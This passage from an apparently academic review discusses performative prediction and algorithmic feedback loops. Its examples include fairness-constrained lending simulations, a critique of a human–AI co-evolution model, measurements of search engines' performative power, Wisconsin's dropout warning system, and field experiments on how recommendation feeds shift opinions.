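Most of this work is about whether fairness rules make banks lend too much. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that a bank can also harm itself by lending too little. They compare policies that give different weights to the bank's losses and to fairness. The bank chooses among these policies using historical data, but the researchers evaluate each policy on the population it produces after one round.

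The first loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point earns nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If the borrower defaults, their score falls and the bank can refuse the next application at no further cost. The bank therefore gains from lending to applicants slightly below its break-even point. An analysis of historical data would not show this gain.

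They tested this on the same 2003 credit data, with a bank that gains 1 on repayment and loses 5 on default. They measured fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, with a lower rate being fairer. With almost no weight on fairness, the bank's threshold for Black applicants was about 655. When a repayment added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, lowering that threshold to about 580 was better for the bank, the worse-off group or both than any policy that put less weight on fairness, and worse for neither. The equivalent threshold was about 620 when a repayment added 37.5 points and 550 when it added 150. The threshold for White applicants stayed the same.

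The result changed when fairness meant equal rejection rates. The bank could then narrow the gap by rejecting more white applicants, and at one fairness weight it raised their threshold from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants were the majority, the lost loans outweighed the gains, and the bank did best with no weight on fairness.

This doesn't contradict the harm that Liu and colleagues found, because Valdrighi and colleagues count rejections instead of credit scores. Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that a rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero and note that the real effect of a rejection is small compared with that of a default. With the usual score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default, a loan is better for an applicant's score than a rejection when the chance of repayment is above 67% if there is no penalty,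 but above only 44% if the penalty is 50. Any claim that the extra loans help borrowers' scores therefore depends on the assumed penalty, although the bank's gain does not.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case in which the bank benefits from harming applicants. They assumed that scores fall by 150 points after a default and never rise, and they judged the bank by the accuracy of its decisions. As the bank accepted more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores fell. The bank then correctly rejected them, which improved its accuracy. The error fell because the borrowers had become worse risks, which makes this an example of steering. When the researchers judged the bank by its profits and losses instead, the extra loans brought it no benefit.

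### Reliance on language models

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, apply the same kind of reasoning to people who hand their thinking to language models. Their concern is that people think less as they rely on AI, while new models learn from text that contains more and more AI output. They describe this with three quantities: human cognitive capacity H, the quality of the shared data Q and model capability M. Reliance on AI, u, runs from 0 to 1. After substituting their formulas for AI-generated content, the equations are:

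Rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

Rate of change of Q = cH − dαuM + r_Q

Rate of change of M = eQ − fβαuM + r_M

People's own thinking increases human ability, H, and reliance on the models reduces it. Human ability improves the data, which improve the models, while AI-generated content damages both the data and the models. The three r terms represent outside help, such as education, data curation and better model design. In the paper's simulations, all three quantities grow under some settings and level off under others. Under heavy reliance, human ability and data quality decline while the model settles at a level that Wu and colleagues interpret as low diversity.

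They conclude that at a critical level of reliance, the healthy state loses its stability and the system moves to a degraded one. That doesn't follow from their equations. For any fixed u above zero, the equations are linear and have exactly one fixed point, which is always stable, so the system has no second state to move to.

The level at which the system settles falls gradually as reliance increases. With every constant set to 1 and no outside help, a reliance of 0.25 gives H = 3, Q = 3 and M = 12, while a reliance of 0.5 gives H = 1, Q = 1 and M = 2. When reliance is very low, H takes a long time to reach its resting level, so it can appear to grow endlessly in a short simulation.

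The loop is also incomplete, because Wu and colleagues describe model capability (M) as feeding back into human cognition (H), but M doesn't appear in the equation for H. If reliance rose as models improved, the loop would close and the equations would become nonlinear, which might allow a real tipping point.

Wu and colleagues assume values for all of the model's parameters, including the level of reliance, the strength of every effect and the amount of outside help, and they give no units for human cognition or data quality. They acknowledge that the model isn't quantitatively validated and present it as a framework for studying possible feedback. Some of the lending simulations, by contrast, start from recorded scores and repayment rates. To test their model, Wu and colleagues propose checking whether people who rely more on AI write with a less varied vocabulary, and whether models trained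 on AI-generated text do worse on unfamiliar material.

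## What has been measured in deployed systems

Researchers choose how strongly people respond to a model in a simulation, but have to measure that response in a deployed system. They could measure three links in the feedback loop: from the model to people's behaviour, from behaviour to the recorded data, and from those data to the next model. The best field evidence is on the first link.

### Performative power

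Performative power is a measure of how much a firm can change participants' behaviour or data by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it by comparing two versions of each participant u. Let z(u) be the participant's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) the data the same participant would produce if the firm switched to algorithm f. Then

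P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)],

where E is the expected value. The investigator chooses the participants, the algorithms to consider and the distance. For a video site, the participants could be viewers and the distance a difference in hours watched, or they could be video makers and the distance a change in what they produce.

The sensitivity ε is a rate per unit of change in the model's parameters, but performative power is a total, so an outsider can study it without knowing those parameters. Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that trains on its existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant and P is the firm's performative power. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can lower the performative risk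 by at most 0.04.

P is the largest effect of any available action, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. One convenient action is swapping the top two items on a page. Suppose the swap lowers a viewer's chance of choosing the formerly top item by an average of β. A site that made the swap for everyone would then move its viewers by at least β, so P is at least β. Extending the effect from one viewer to all of them assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does.

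Hardt and colleagues applied the argument to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Search engines order ads by a score, and when two ads have almost the same score, which one comes first is close to random. Narayanan and Kalyanam compared such near-ties and found that the first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023.

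A lower bound on a firm's power can show that the firm is powerful, but it can't show that the firm is weak. To apply the result that a firm with little power has little to gain from steering, one needs an upper bound, which a single experiment can't provide.

### Rearranging search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured, without Google's cooperation, how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. The European Commission's case against Google depended partly on the size of this effect. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in eye-catching boxes, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

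The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension they had built. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension randomly picked an arrangement and altered the page before it became visible. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still be conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages the extension couldn't read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

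| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box added and moved down one place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Ads and shopping box added and moved down one place | 66% |

The estimates in the last four rows are less certain because they cover only the 3.2% of searches for which Google showed a shopping box. The extension could hide boxes and ads but not create them, so "added" means compared with pages where the extension had hidden them.

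In the simplest swap, the top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Google's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.19. This is about 40 times the figure for the ads, mainly because people click on top results far more often than on ads.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried are close to performatively stable, so a search engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to keep whatever order it already had, even a worse one. Google's own first choice still drew more clicks at the top than the other results did when the extension promoted them, which suggests that Google's order wasn't arbitrary.

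The participants were acquaintances of the researchers rather than a random sample, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. The short time scale is a bigger limitation, because the experiment measured only how people respond to one rearranged page.

If good results stayed low on the page for months, users might scroll further or leave. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. A search engine can also learn from clicks, but Google's ranking process is proprietary, so the experiment on Google's results couldn't measure how clicks affected later rankings.

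### Dropout forecasts in Wisconsin

Unlike a search ranking, which affects users directly, a forecast that a pupil will drop out changes nothing unless someone at the school reads it and acts on it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used over 40 features to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that DEWS covered grades 6 to 9, but the main evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), gives grades 5 to 8. The evaluation focuses on the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 pupils.

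The scores predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk. When one pupil who graduated on time was compared with one who didn't, the on-time graduate had the better score about 80% of the time.

As probabilities of graduating, the scores were much too low, especially for white pupils. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

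Accuracy can't show whether the warnings helped. As with the forecasts of hospital readmission, a warning that leads people to prevent the predicted outcome looks wrong afterward, so warnings can appear more accurate when everyone ignores them.

To estimate the effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils with nearly tied scores, as the advertising study had done with near-ties. A pupil was labeled high-risk if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 fell below 0.785. Pupils just either side of that cutoff are almost alike, but the state advised schools to attend first to those with the label. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

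These results are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a large benefit. Five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Some former pupils feared harm. One told The Markup, in *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), that by listing children as high risk, "you're already labeling them."

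The estimate applies only to pupils near the line. It could also overstate the total benefit, because a counsellor with fixed hours may give labelled pupils time that those just above the line would otherwise have received.

Performative prediction assumes that deploying a model can change the data, but Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) could affect graduation only if school staff acted on its scores. About two thirds of districts regularly logged on to view them. The state didn't require schools to act on the scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what help followed. If the risk labels didn't affect graduation, then ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model, was effectively zero for that outcome, and DEWS was an ordinary forecasting system.

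Better forecasts might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the features and another only on features of schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If an intervention raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. This assumes the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested, but it suggests that Wisconsin lacked effective help more than it lacked accurate predictions.

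### Feeds and opinions

Earlier observational studies of YouTube reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they couldn't separate what the algorithm offered from what viewers already wanted. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building a site that resembled YouTube and assigning recommendations at random. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage.

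In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four suggestions. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the side of the video just watched. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

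Their opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons showed none. The two exceptions were both in the experiment with the largest final sample. Under the slanted system, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment compared increasingly extreme videos with videos of constant extremity and found no difference in opinions.

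A longer experiment on the social network X found larger effects, but only when users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved a combined index of political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party allegiance nor hostility between the parties changed detectably.

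Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A likely reason, found by Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following them after it was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. Brown and colleagues added this kind of memory to the theory. Because of it, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can show no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's opinions earlier.

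Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had opted out of X's default, the algorithmic feed, respond differently from those who hadn't. Only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed beforehand.

Both experiments measured how models affect behaviour and opinions. Another experiment on X gives limited evidence of how behaviour affects data. Researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds, and according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. If a platform trains its ranking on time and likes, those data would push the next model back towards ranking hostile posts higher. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 X users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection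 of value tensions in engagement*, and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how an account's recorded behaviour changes what the system shows it next. They ran 323 tests over 27 weeks, in which they fed fake accounts Democratic or Republican content and then collected over 280,000 recommendations. The two kinds of account received systematically different political content. This shows personalisation, which can happen without any retraining. Because the accounts were fake, the study could not measure whether the recommendations changed users' opinions.

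### Slow effects, wide effects and retraining

Short experiments can miss effects that build up. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, five showings could raise the chance of a click from 50% to only about 51%, while thousands could make a click almost certain. Liu and colleagues would probably have missed a shift of 0.01 per session. Over 30 sessions, such shifts would add up to 0.3 if none of them faded, but a single session can't show whether they fade.

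Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that spread through a population. Suppose a new feed moves each user's opinion by one point directly, and by three more once all their friends have it. A trial on a few scattered users would find an effect of one point, but a full launch would produce four. A full launch can also change the supply of content, because video makers adapt to what the platform promotes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments kept the available videos largely fixed.

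Randomising whole communities helps account for effects that spread between people. In a 2014 trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, which is too short to see whether an eighth-grader graduates, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

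None of these field studies follows a deployed system through several retrainings, so none tests whether the feedback loop settles as the theorems predict. Such a test could take years, as in Wisconsin. The state trained new models every year, but only on pupils old enough to have graduated, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14. On that schedule, the first pupils with scores entered the training data in 2018–19, and the data did not consist entirely of pupils with scores until 2022–23, just as the system was ending.
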